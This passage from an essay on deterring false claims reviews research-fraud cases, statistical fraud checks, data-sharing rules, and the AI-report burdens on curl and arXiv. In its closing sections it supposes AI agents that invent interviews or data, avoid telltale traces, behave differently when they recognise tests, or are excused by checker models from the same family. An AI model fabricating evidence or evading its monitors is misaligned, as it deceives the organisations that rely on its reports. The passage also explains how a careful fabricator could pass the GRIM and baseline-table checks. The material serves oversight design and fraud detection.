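That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the main experiment, rule-breaking approvals were also below 1% when the risk manager never audited, so audits had little to prevent. The spot checks also found almost nothing, whereas 26% of the full audits found a problem. If the trader had misreported at the same rate in both cases, checking one claim in four should have found a problem at least 6% of the time. Fear of audits can't easily explain the gap, because a trader has less to fear from one check than from four. Perhaps many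 of the problems were inconsistencies between two claims, which checking one claim can't reveal. Spot checks are more promising when a false conclusion requires many false steps.

### AI checkers with the maker's blind spots

Overseers can lower c by having AI models check claims. Catalini and colleagues warn that this "manufactures false confidence", because the checker may have the same blind spots as the system that made the claim.

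Suppose 20% of claims are false and an AI checker catches half of them. An overseer runs five such checkers, and all five approve a claim. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, one false claim in 32 gets past all five, and the chance that the approved claim is false is below 1%. If they all miss the same half, the four extra checkers add nothing, and the chance is 11%. The overseer can't tell from the approvals which case applies.

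Shared blind spots also weaken deterrence. Here d should be the probability of detecting the falsehoods an agent would actually tell. A checker might catch half of a standard set of planted errors but only a tenth of the errors that a model of the same family finds convincing. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, an overseer who relied on the planted errors would think that checking 40% of claims was enough, when even checking all of them wouldn't be. Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots comes from an economic theory, and how closely the mistakes of real makers and checkers coincide has to be measured.

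### Rationing claims

Where claims take little effort to make, some overseers have responded by reducing the reward for them or limiting how many they accept. The curl project, which maintains a program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI tools then made false reports very easy to write. One report shown in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for a talk by project leader Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes a crash that never happened in a function that doesn't exist. Stenberg and his colleagues had to investigate such reports before rejecting them.

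A stranger who sends in a false report loses very little when the project rejects it. If L is close to zero, G/(G + L) is close to 1, so the project could deter false reports only by checking nearly every report almost perfectly. Instead, it ended its bounty in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the payments had given people too much reason to invent problems.

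Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that invented reports had almost stopped by April, and that the share of reports the project confirmed as real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15%. The deterrence condition predicts this when G falls. But AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so the end of the bounty probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The workload went up anyway. By April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and for several days in October the project received about ten a day, as Stenberg (2026) writes in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Each report takes hours or days to assess. On 5 November an Anthropic scanning service that the project had enrolled in sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary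 bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining claim was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw that the claim described.

Penalties for lying are little help with a pile of reports like this, since most of them described something real. The overseer spends c on checking true claims as well as false ones. The curl project therefore now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not AI helped to write them. Since 26 October it has also handled flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help. Stenberg concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that handling flaws publicly doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them. He isn't worried that people will publish serious flaws by mistake, because reporters hardly ever understate a problem. The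 project can expect reporters, like Townsend's borrower, to err mainly in their own favour.

arXiv, the largest archive for research papers that have not yet been through peer review, tried a heavier penalty before it tried rationing. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), but only on "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. This makes L large but leaves d small, because a moderately careful author can remove such traces before submitting.

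On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports that submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Gault (2026) reports that the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said a fairly small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time with poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

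Rejected papers count towards the limit of two submissions a month. Avasthi (2026), a scientist who opposes the policy, objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record. But counting rejections is useful because it penalizes weak submissions, which previously carried hardly any penalty. An author whose paper is turned down has used up one of that month's two submissions. This matters only to people with more than two papers to submit, and it affects productive honest authors as well as careless ones.

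The limit is also fairly easy to avoid. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted when arXiv announced it. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new limit.

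## Research frauds built on evidence nobody checked

A scientist caught inventing data can lose their career, so L in the deterrence condition is large, and even a modest chance of detection should keep most people honest. In the four cases below, that chance was very small for a while because one person controlled the data and nobody else traced it to its source.

### Diederik Stapel's school experiments

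Stapel was a social psychologist and dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, known for striking findings about how people judge one another. The three universities where he had worked investigated him together and published the results in the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees' *Falende wetenschap* (2012). Stapel usually developed a theory and designed an experiment in detail with a junior colleague, who prepared the questionnaires and any rewards, such as chocolate bars. Stapel loaded everything into his car, saying he would take it to a school, and threw it away. Then he sat down with a blank questionnaire and typed in the answers himself. At other times he altered genuine data, or offered colleagues an old data set that he said he had never had time to analyse.

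Stapel gave the colleague a file of invented scores, and journal reviewers saw the statistics calculated from it. A phone call to the school would have exposed him, but he said that the schools dealt only with him. He told people in Tilburg that he was running a study in Groningen, and told people in Groningen the reverse. Those who asked for raw data got excuses, and sometimes threats and insults, according to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies (UPDATE)* (2011). The call would have cost little, but a doctoral student who made it would have been accusing the person who decided whether they graduated.

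Three junior researchers in Tilburg reported Diederik Stapel in August 2011, after collecting details for months. Three others had warned the faculty's managers earlier, and two professors had noticed data that looked too good to be true, but nobody had followed this up. The investigating committees eventually found fraud in 55 publications, the oldest from 2004, so some false claims had gone uncorrected for about seven years. They also found strong signs of fraud in ten older papers, going back to 1996.

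Three committees and six statisticians took more than a year to check all of Stapel's work. They compared the data files with the questionnaires and the published results. When they sorted participants by score instead of by participant number, they could see answers that Stapel had copied from one experiment to another. In one article, the average scores in supposedly independent repetitions matched to four decimal places. Some of his experiments explained 85% or 95% of the variation in the outcome, compared with an average of 22% in a sample of articles from two journals in his field.

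By 2011, none of the original data survived for the 32 publications from Stapel's years in Amsterdam, so evidence that someone could have checked in 1996 was gone. The committee responsible for that period could report only strong signs of fraud in some of the publications, and Stapel said he didn't remember committing any there.

### Michael LaCour's canvassing survey

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year. LaCour posted the data, which contained repeated survey answers from 11,948 voters.

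Anyone could download LaCour's data file, but it didn't show that any voter had answered a survey. Reviewers didn't have the voters' names, and repeating the study would have been very expensive. LaCour claimed to have received $793,000 in research grants. *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (Bartlett, 2015) reports that he later admitted there had been none.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two political scientists who admired LaCour's study, wanted to extend it. They began a pilot on 6 May 2015, and far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. According to *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015), they asked the survey firm on 15 May how it had recruited so many people. The firm had never heard of the project or the employee they asked for, and said it couldn't do much of what LaCour had described.

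Over the next two days they and Peter Aronow, a statistician, worked out how someone could have fabricated the data. Voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. People usually answer such a question rather differently the second time, but the first and second answers of voters no canvasser had visited had a correlation of 0.97. The first answers also had the same distribution as those in a national survey from 2012, although LaCour had supposedly recruited two separate groups in Los Angeles County. Later answers looked like the first ones plus random noise. In one comparison group, 231 of 1,203 voters chose 50 the first time, as people often do on such scales, but only 34 of 1,039 did the second time.

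Broockman and colleagues then used a few lines of code to add random noise to the national survey data, and got results that they couldn't statistically distinguish from one of LaCour's later rounds. They could make this comparison only because an unrelated article's author had posted the survey data. They wrote that no single irregularity was definitive, and relied on the combination.

On 19 May, Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. The journal did so on 28 May, without LaCour's agreement, a little over five months after publishing it. LaCour admitted giving false information about the funding and the payments to respondents, but he defended the findings and said he had deleted the original survey records to protect respondents' privacy.

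### The Surgisphere hospital database

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were then giving to COVID-19 patients. It reported that patients who received them were more likely to die in hospital. The data supposedly covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and came from Surgisphere, a small American company run by Sapan Desai, one of the study's four authors. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

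Reviewers saw tables that summarised Surgisphere's database. They couldn't inspect the patient records, and they couldn't contact the hospitals because the paper didn't name them. Surgisphere said that its agreements with the hospitals prevented it from sharing the data.

Outsiders compared the tables with public information instead. Journalists at *Guardian Australia* noticed that the study counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned an Asian hospital to the wrong continent. On 28 May more than a hundred researchers published an open letter with further objections. One was that the African figures implied that hospitals working with Surgisphere had treated about a quarter of the continent's known cases, recorded 40% of its deaths, and kept detailed electronic records of them all.

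Desai's three co-authors then asked independent auditors to examine the database. Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data set or its contracts with hospitals, again citing confidentiality, and the auditors withdrew. On 4 June, 13 days after publication, the three retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". They did not conclude that Surgisphere had invented the records. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the retraction of another Surgisphere study the same day, about five weeks after that study appeared.

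### The paper on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had given an AI tool for inventing materials to 1,018 of its scientists in a randomised order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists at MIT, publicly praised the work.

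The evidence consisted of statistics and charts based on what Toner-Rodgers described as the company's internal records. He didn't name the company, so readers couldn't ask it whether the experiment had taken place. A leading economics journal was reviewing the paper but had not published it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. They couldn't resolve his questions, so they took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May, about six months after the paper's release, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT has not published its findings, citing student privacy, so outsiders can't tell what the review consisted of or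 whether Toner-Rodgers had any genuine data.

### Control of the data and borrowed trust

The four cases differ in how much data other people could see. Stapel's colleagues had his files and LaCour's file was public, while Desai and Toner-Rodgers showed only summaries. But in all four, only one person could say where the numbers had come from. Everyone else lacked provenance, a record linking a reported result to the work that produced it.

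Confidentiality helps keep that path hidden, but honest researchers invoke it too. A hospital may forbid a company to publish its patients' records, so a refusal to publish them is only weak evidence of fraud. Refusing to show them to an auditor who has promised to keep them secret is much stronger evidence, because an honest company could usually arrange that. Desai's co-authors met such a refusal and learned more from it than reviewers could learn from the paper.

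The results were also plausible in outline. NASW (2016), the American association of science writers, noted that Broockman and Kalla's own later canvassing research appeared to vindicate the face-to-face method. On 5 June 2020, the day after the *Lancet* retraction, researchers running a large British trial reported that hydroxychloroquine didn't help hospital patients. A fabricator can therefore guess a roughly correct conclusion, and an overseer who checks only whether it is believable will miss the invented evidence. Stapel's colleagues even called his data too good to be true, but they meant it as a sincere compliment, according to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies (UPDATE)*.

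People accepted data with no documented origin because they trusted someone associated with it. A reader who saw Green's name on LaCour's paper could reasonably assume that an experienced political scientist had examined the survey. The *Lancet* study appeared to have four authors vouching for its data, but three of them were relying on the fourth. Toner-Rodgers had no co-author, but two famous economists publicly supported him. Stapel was famous himself, and his reputation protected his students' papers.

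The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) recounts that the committees in the Stapel case also criticised the editors and reviewers of international journals. *The Levelt critique of social psychology is “sloppy science”*, an opinion piece in Tilburg's university newspaper, Univers, defends the reviewers, arguing that fraud is very rare, that each reviewer sees only one or two of a fraudster's papers, and that the invented effects are usually plausible. This is a fair defence of individual reviewers, but it also explains why fabricators have so little to fear from peer review. A reviewer who doesn't expect fraud has no reason to call the school to check that the data are real.

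### Insiders and outsiders

Stapel's junior colleagues exposed him. They could watch how he worked, and they noticed things that no reader of his papers could have seen. They also depended on him for their careers, which may be one reason exposing him took so long. In the other three cases, outsiders without special access raised the alarm. Broockman and Kalla tried to do the same work, the critics of Surgisphere counted deaths, and the computer scientist asked how the tool worked.

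Exposing these frauds still required insiders. LaCour's graduate adviser confronted him, Desai's co-authors demanded an audit, and MIT could question its own student. An outsider who finds an impossible number can ask for an explanation but usually can't force anyone to give one.

Fraudulent claims seem to be exposed sooner when they are important. The *Lancet* study changed a global trial during a pandemic, and thousands of researchers read it within days. LaCour's study impressed two people enough that they tried to build on it. Four well-known cases can't establish the pattern, but less famous papers do tend to survive much longer, even after someone reports concerns. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) covers 891 suspect papers that the researchers reported to journals. By April 2024 the journals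 had decided 263 of the cases, and the estimated median time to a decision was 38 months. Only 13% of papers got a decision within a year.

Of the 263 decisions, 227 ended in a retraction or a published expression of concern. Shivantha and colleagues take this as a sign that their suspicions were usually right. Journals may have dealt with the clearest cases first, which would make the undecided papers less likely to be false. However, some cases the team considered simple were still open.

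### Checks that need no raw data

Some invented results contain mistakes that a reader can find with a calculator. In 2017, Nick Brown and James Heathers published one way to find them, the GRIM test. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

Suppose the hospital's agent reports that 40 nurses rated the new letters on that scale and that their average rating was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 207 gives an average of 5.175, and 208 gives 5.20. No total gives 5.19, so the agent misreported either the average or the number of nurses.

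With 40 nurses, only 40 of every 100 averages with two decimal places are possible. A single made-up average therefore has a 40% chance of passing, and five have about a 1% chance of all passing. With 100 or more nurses, every such average is possible, so the test is useless. It is also useless if each nurse's score is an average of several questions, unless the group is very small.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology papers, and about half contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 of the papers and received nine sets, all of which confirmed a reporting error. The test doesn't identify the cause of an error, so someone still has to investigate. Many such errors are innocent, for instance when a few people skipped a question and the authors forgot to mention it.

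Another check uses the table near the start of most medical trial reports, which compares the groups before treatment. If patients are assigned at random, the groups will differ slightly in traits such as average age and weight. A statistician can calculate the probability that chance alone would make them differ at least that much. Over many honest trials, these probabilities should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Invented groups tend to be too alike, while cheating on the random assignment may make the groups too different.

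The British anaesthetist John Carlisle used this method in 2012 on the trials of a single researcher. The investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026). Klang and Olsson applied his method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found 26.2% in the two extremes of the distribution, where chance should put 10%.

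Much of that excess may have innocent causes. When Klang and Olsson allowed for authors who had confused two common measures of spread, the share fell to 20.6%. The method also assumes that measurements such as height and weight are unrelated. If all the measurements in each trial were strongly correlated, the share would fall to 9.2%, about what would be expected by chance, though Klang and Olsson think such strong correlations are unlikely. Most of the extreme trials had groups that were too different, which suggests faulty random assignment or reporting errors at least as much as invented patients.

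Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, found no widespread problem in 167 trials from spine research journals. Five trials had groups that were suspiciously alike, when one or two would be expected by chance. Levayer and colleagues offer explanations for three of the five, but one explanation is that the trial came from a research group already under suspicion, in which case the test seems to have worked as intended.

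A flagged trial is a reason to ask for more evidence. If 5% of trials were invented, and the test flagged half of those and 10% of the honest ones, only about a fifth of flagged trials would be invented, so an overseer who rejected every flagged trial would mostly reject honest work.

### What a careful fabricator could still pass

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees point out that Stapel filled in his data by hand in a simple way, which almost always leaves traces, and that fabricating data with more advanced statistical methods might not leave any. His colleagues knew that he was not strong in statistics.

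A better fabricator would invent the individual answers first. If a program makes up 40 whole-number ratings and then calculates their average, the result always passes the GRIM test. If it invents patients and assigns them to groups at random, the baseline table looks like one from an honest trial. It can also leave some answers blank and make the invented respondents favour round numbers. None of this takes much more work than LaCour's random noise. As Levayer and colleagues note, fabrication is even easier for somebody who runs a genuine trial and changes only the outcomes, because the baseline table is then real.

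Comparison with outside facts is harder to pass. Desai's database had to match the number of deaths in Australia, and a fabricator can't know in advance which public figure someone will look up. The hardest check to pass is contact with the supposed source. LaCour could have chosen better noise, but the survey firm would still have known that it never did the project. Overseers can also ask who paid for the work. The training run in the hospital's report should have produced a $400,000 bill, which the company that rents out the chips can confirm in minutes. An agent that never trained the model wouldn't have that bill, though having it wouldn't prove that the error rates were right.

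### Fraud as a business

The four cases concern individuals, but companies called paper mills sell invented papers, or authorship of them, to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every 1.5 years, while the number of all scientific papers was doubling about every 15 years. Retractions were doubling only every 3.3 years, so journals were falling further behind.

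These figures count papers that someone suspects, so better detection could explain some of the growth. They can also miss well-made fakes.

The same study also implicated some of the editors who check papers. At *PLOS ONE*, a small group of editors had handled 1.3% of all papers but about 30% of those later retracted, and some had sent their own papers to one another. A check by a complicit editor has a detection probability near zero in the deterrence condition, and adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. A paper mill with a complicit editor can sell the same service repeatedly, whereas Stapel had to deceive his reviewers anew for each paper.

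### How far the comparison with AI goes

We know about research fraud only from the cases somebody caught, which are probably the clumsier ones. The copied answers and overly regular noise show how Stapel and LaCour fabricated data, but not how often such fabrication is caught. An AI agent that can write a statistical simulation in seconds has little reason to leave those traces. Detection rates estimated from human fraud are therefore likely to be too high for data invented by a capable agent.

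Human fraudsters risked their careers, so a severe penalty isn't enough to deter people who don't expect anyone to check. An AI agent has no career to risk and faces only the scores and penalties its developers set.

Fabrication by an AI model can do more harm than fabrication by one researcher because many organizations use copies of the same model. Stapel's fabrications affected his own papers and those of the people who relied on him. If a model has learned to invent interviews when it can't reach anyone, every hospital that uses it may receive invented interviews at the same time.

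But copying also gives overseers a method that Stapel's universities never had. They can give the same model hundreds of tasks in which the phones don't work and see what it reports. If it invents interviews in 1% of such tasks, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The results are a good guide to real work only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, which is hard to establish if the model can recognise a test.

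Overseers can also record far more of an agent's work than of a person's. Nobody tracked where Stapel drove, but a telephone system can list every call the hospital's agent makes. As long as the agent can't edit that list, the hospital can partly check interviews with nurses that it otherwise couldn't check at all. It could use the list to confirm that the agent made the calls, but it would need recordings to check what the nurses said.

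Stapel at first told investigators that he was too unwell to meet them, and he could no longer say for certain whether some of his papers were fraudulent. An AI agent is easier to question, because an overseer can restore a saved copy from the moment it finished its report and ask about the fifth interview a hundred times. Honest answers should agree with one another and with the records, but a dishonest agent can also be consistent if it invented the details in advance and kept them in its notes. Its answers are further claims, so repeated questioning helps mainly when the overseer can compare the answers with something the agent doesn't control.

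The junior colleagues who exposed Stapel had seen how his data reached them and had spent months comparing notes. An AI agent that works alone has no such colleagues, but a hospital could give a second model access to the agent's records and reward it for reporting problems that turn out to be real. Unlike a doctoral student checking a supervisor's work, the second model wouldn't depend on the first for a degree. But if both came from the same training, the second might accept the first one's excuses.

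## What changes when authors must hand over their data

In those four cases, people asked for data only after someone became suspicious. Journals and research funders can instead require every author to hand over data, which changes how much work authors and checkers have to do.

Requiring authors to hand over their data makes their claims easier to check. An editor who has one row of measurements per patient can recalculate an average in a minute and look for copied rows. The requirement also makes faking harder, because a fabricator who used to invent ten averages now has to invent thousands of values that agree with those averages and with one another. And it drives some authors away before anyone checks their data. Some expect an editor to catch them, while others have lost their files or don't want the extra work.

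Requiring authors to hand over their data can't prove that anybody collected it, as Michael LaCour's public data file showed. If the hospital demanded the nurses' answers, its agent could fabricate a file of forty rows, 31 of them favourable, in seconds.

### Forty-one requests for raw data

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *Molecular Brain*, asked for the data behind 41 of the 180 manuscripts he had handled since 2017 (*No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa, 2020). He wanted the measurements for every sample and complete images, including those of western blots, laboratory tests that show proteins as dark bands on a membrane.

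Authors withdrew 21 manuscripts without sending any data. Others resubmitted the remaining 20, and Miyakawa rejected 19 of those because the data were insufficient. Nine of the 19 had partial data or none, and in seven the data didn't match the results in the paper. In two he found duplicated or spliced images. He sent one manuscript out for review, and the journal published it.

Miyakawa asked for data only when results looked "too beautiful to be true", for example when measurements varied very little despite few samples. So the 40 failures out of 41 are weak evidence about the journal's other submissions. He points out that he wouldn't have asked a more careful fabricator, who would have made the results look less perfect.

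The withdrawals are also hard to interpret. Miyakawa's letters asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections as well as raw data, and an author who didn't want to do that work could submit to a journal that asked for less. Miyakawa suspects that some of the data never existed. He doubts that many authors were saving their data for future papers, since he had mostly asked for images that offer little to analyse further.

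Fourteen of the 40 papers that Miyakawa's data requests had kept out of his own journal, *Molecular Brain*, later appeared in other journals. Twelve of those were in journals that require or recommend sharing data with readers who ask, so Miyakawa requested the data for those 12. Ten authors didn't reply, one refused, and one sent data for one sample per condition instead of six. Since March 2020, *Molecular Brain* has required authors to deposit their data before publication, with exceptions for legal and ethical reasons.

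### What patient-level data revealed

John Carlisle, whose test for baseline tables exposed an earlier fraud, is also an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He coloured the cells by value, sorted the columns in different ways and looked for repeated sequences.

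He used "false data" to mean duplicated figures or rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, so the term includes some honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its problems were bad enough that a journal would have had to retract it.

| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
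| All submissions | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Several later papers get these figures wrong. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% as the share of all trials submitted to the journal, but the correct figure is 14%, which Shivantha and colleagues quote. *Editorial commitment to trust and integrity in science* (Palermo, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2025) describes the trials as published rather than submitted, although the editor-in-chief of *Anaesthesia* is one of its signatories.

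The gap between 44% and 2% also overstates how much the spreadsheets helped, because Carlisle didn't choose the 153 trials at random. Until March 2019 he requested data only when he had a reason for suspicion, such as an implausible result or an author with a bad record. He got 16 spreadsheets that way, and eight contained false data. After that the journal routinely asked for data from seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt and India, and for any trial it had provisionally accepted. This brought in 137 spreadsheets, of which 59 contained false data. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample".

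Comparing all the submissions in the two periods avoids most of this problem. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the change and in 61 of 212 (29%) after it, while the share of trials submitted with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%. The spreadsheets probably explain most of the rise in false data found, though submissions may have got worse or Carlisle may have got better at spotting problems. By his definition, 29% is a minimum, because he had no patient-level data for 75 of the later trials.

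The choice of countries seems to have affected the zombie rate much more than the rate of false data. In the second period, 29 spreadsheets came from outside the seven countries. About four in ten contained false data, much like the rest, but Carlisle called only one of the 29 trials a zombie, compared with 34 of the 108 from the seven countries. He knew where each trial came from when he judged it, and he acknowledges that this may have influenced him. Nobody else rated the trials independently.

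Carlisle's figures also show why it isn't enough to request data only from authors who seem suspicious. His baseline test gave no strong warning for 84% of the trials with false data. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) went back to 209 trials from the second period. The journal had judged 35 of them bad enough to retract, and had patient-level data for all 35. Bramley and colleagues couldn't reliably pick out those trials by sample size, funding or anything else in the manuscripts.

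Even with the spreadsheets, Carlisle sometimes missed false data at first. He didn't notice repeated sequences of numbers in one trial until its fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Another trial had already been published when he sorted its 536 patients by age, height and weight and saw that somebody had copied whole blocks of their data. He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet.

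Checking took about three hours per trial on average, according to Ioannidis, or about seven hours for each trial found to have false data and eleven and a half for each zombie. Journals often take years to deal with suspect papers after publication, so checking beforehand seems well worth the time. But here too, authors could submit to other journals, and about a third of the trials with false data later appeared in print, including 15 zombies.

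### Asking everyone

*Anaesthesia* later tested a more even-handed rule (Bramley, 2024, *Ask, and it shall be given you*). From June 2023 to February 2024, it asked for patient-level data and statistical code whenever it sent a trial out for review. Of 68 author teams, 59 (87%) supplied the data and 24 (35%) clearly supplied code. Some of the others sent files labelled as code that contained none. Only one team withdrew its paper, compared with 21 of 41 for Miyakawa.

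Miyakawa requested data only from authors he had doubts about, which probably explains much of this difference. *Anaesthesia* had also been requesting data for years by 2023, so authors who had no data may have stopped submitting there, though Bramley's figures can't show how many did.

Six of the 68 teams found errors in their own papers as soon as the journal asked for data. An honest author who expects others to check the data has a reason to check it first, so the rule improved some papers before anyone else had checked them. Bramley didn't recalculate any results, so his 87% figure measures willingness to share data, not the accuracy of the papers.

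### Promises to share on request

Many rules require much less than a data file. Since January 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has required applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data. It expects them to share the data by the time they publish or the grant ends, whichever comes first, but it accepts legal, ethical and technical reasons for holding data back.

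It is too early to say how much effect the NIH policy has had. Ioannidis (2024), in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, called for evidence on whether the new NIH rules work. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* (2026) offers a baseline for part of the field, covering 400 articles from American centres for research on ageing, published from 2017 to 2022. Half had no statement about data, and 49% had a statement that their data were public.

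Journals often require only a statement on whether the data are available. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* (2026) examined 998 papers in dentistry. In journals that required a statement, 97% of papers had one. But in 80% of papers in those journals, the authors said they would share the data on reasonable request, and only 6% of papers linked to data in a repository.

Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 clinical study authors who had said their data were available on request. Of these, 137 replied, and 43, about 10% of those contacted, said they were able and willing to share. Archer and colleagues write in their abstract that 31% "ultimately provided access", but that is a share of the replies, and the email didn't ask anyone to send data.

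Another recent test had somewhat better results. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) found that 52% of requests to brain-imaging researchers got an answer and 29% produced something useful. Researchers were more likely to respond to people they knew. Public links fail less often, but *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research* (2026) found that 18 of 114 datasets described as available were missing, wrong or behind broken links.

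Authors seem much more likely to hand over their data before publication than after. An author whose paper is under review could lose the publication by refusing, which may be why 87% complied at *Anaesthesia*. After publication, an author loses almost nothing by ignoring an email. A promise to share data on request therefore does little to deter fabrication, since a fabricator risks little by making it and may never be asked for the data.

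Ioannidis reports a more encouraging result from *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which required trial authors to share data on request. Almost half did so when his team wrote to them, and reanalysis gave results very close to the published ones. But the authors who sent data may have had the least to hide. According to Bramley and colleagues, *The BMJ* now requires data and code in a public repository for all the research it publishes.

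### Rerunning the code

Since 2019, the American Economic Association's data editor has had a team rerun authors' code before the association's journals publish a paper, rather than relying on the authors' word. Such checks are far from universal. Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues surveyed editors for *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review* (2020) and found that only 14% of the economics journals that answered required authors to share data at all.

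A rerun shows whether the data and code the authors supplied produce the numbers in the paper. It can catch a mistyped figure, a table left over from an earlier draft, or a result that belongs to a different measure. But code runs just as well on invented data, so a rerun can't detect it, and LaCour's file could have passed.

Economists often work with confidential data, such as tax records or company files, that they cannot legally share. Unless someone with permission to use the data reruns the code, the results remain as hard to check as those in the paper about the unnamed company's AI tool.

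### Privacy, cost and data made to order

Researchers can usually address patient privacy, the most common objection to data requirements, by removing names and other identifying details. At *Anaesthesia*, 59 of the 68 teams apparently did so, and only one refused on ethical grounds. When removing these details isn't enough, as with a rare disease, an independent person can examine the records under a promise of confidentiality. Some editors in Hamilton and colleagues' survey already offer this. Almost all the surveyed editors would back a reviewer who asked for raw data, but few would reject a paper if the authors refused. Offering a confidential check therefore does little to deter fabricators, who can decline it with little risk of rejection.

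Cost is a more serious obstacle for some kinds of data. Miyakawa admits that his own database of mouse behaviour contains only the measurements, because he can't afford to store and share all the video. Palermo and colleagues also complain that integrity checks are labour-intensive. But *Anaesthesia* received a trial about every two days, so checking all of them, at three hours each, would take around 550 hours a year, or a third of a full-time job. Carlisle suggests that a journal could employ an analyst part-time. A journal that can't afford even this could check a random sample.

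The hardest objection to answer is that authors can fabricate the data they hand over. Ioannidis notes that a shared spreadsheet is a final version and may have gone through dozens of rounds of cleaning and manipulation since someone entered the first number. He thinks that Carlisle caught the clumsy cases, and that a spreadsheet with no visible problems doesn't show that a trial is sound.

The best response is to audit the data at its source. Companies that test new drugs already pay monitors to compare trial data with patients' hospital records. Suppose a quarter of the patients in a trial are invented. An auditor who asks the hospital for the records of ten patients, chosen at random, has a 94% chance of picking at least one who doesn't exist. The audit takes a day or two of work. More realistic fake data won't help the fabricator, who would need to plant false records in the hospital's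 own system or find an accomplice there.

Another response is to make researchers register a study before they collect data. Registration alone is weak protection against fabrication, because a fabricator can fill in the form too. Bramley and colleagues found that authors had registered 33 of the 35 worst trials, about the same proportion as for the others. An auditor can still use the registration to learn where and when to visit while patients are joining the trial. Registration can also expose selective reporting if the authors say in advance exactly what they will analyse, but only 11 of the 209 trials had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper.

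### When a convincing spreadsheet costs almost nothing

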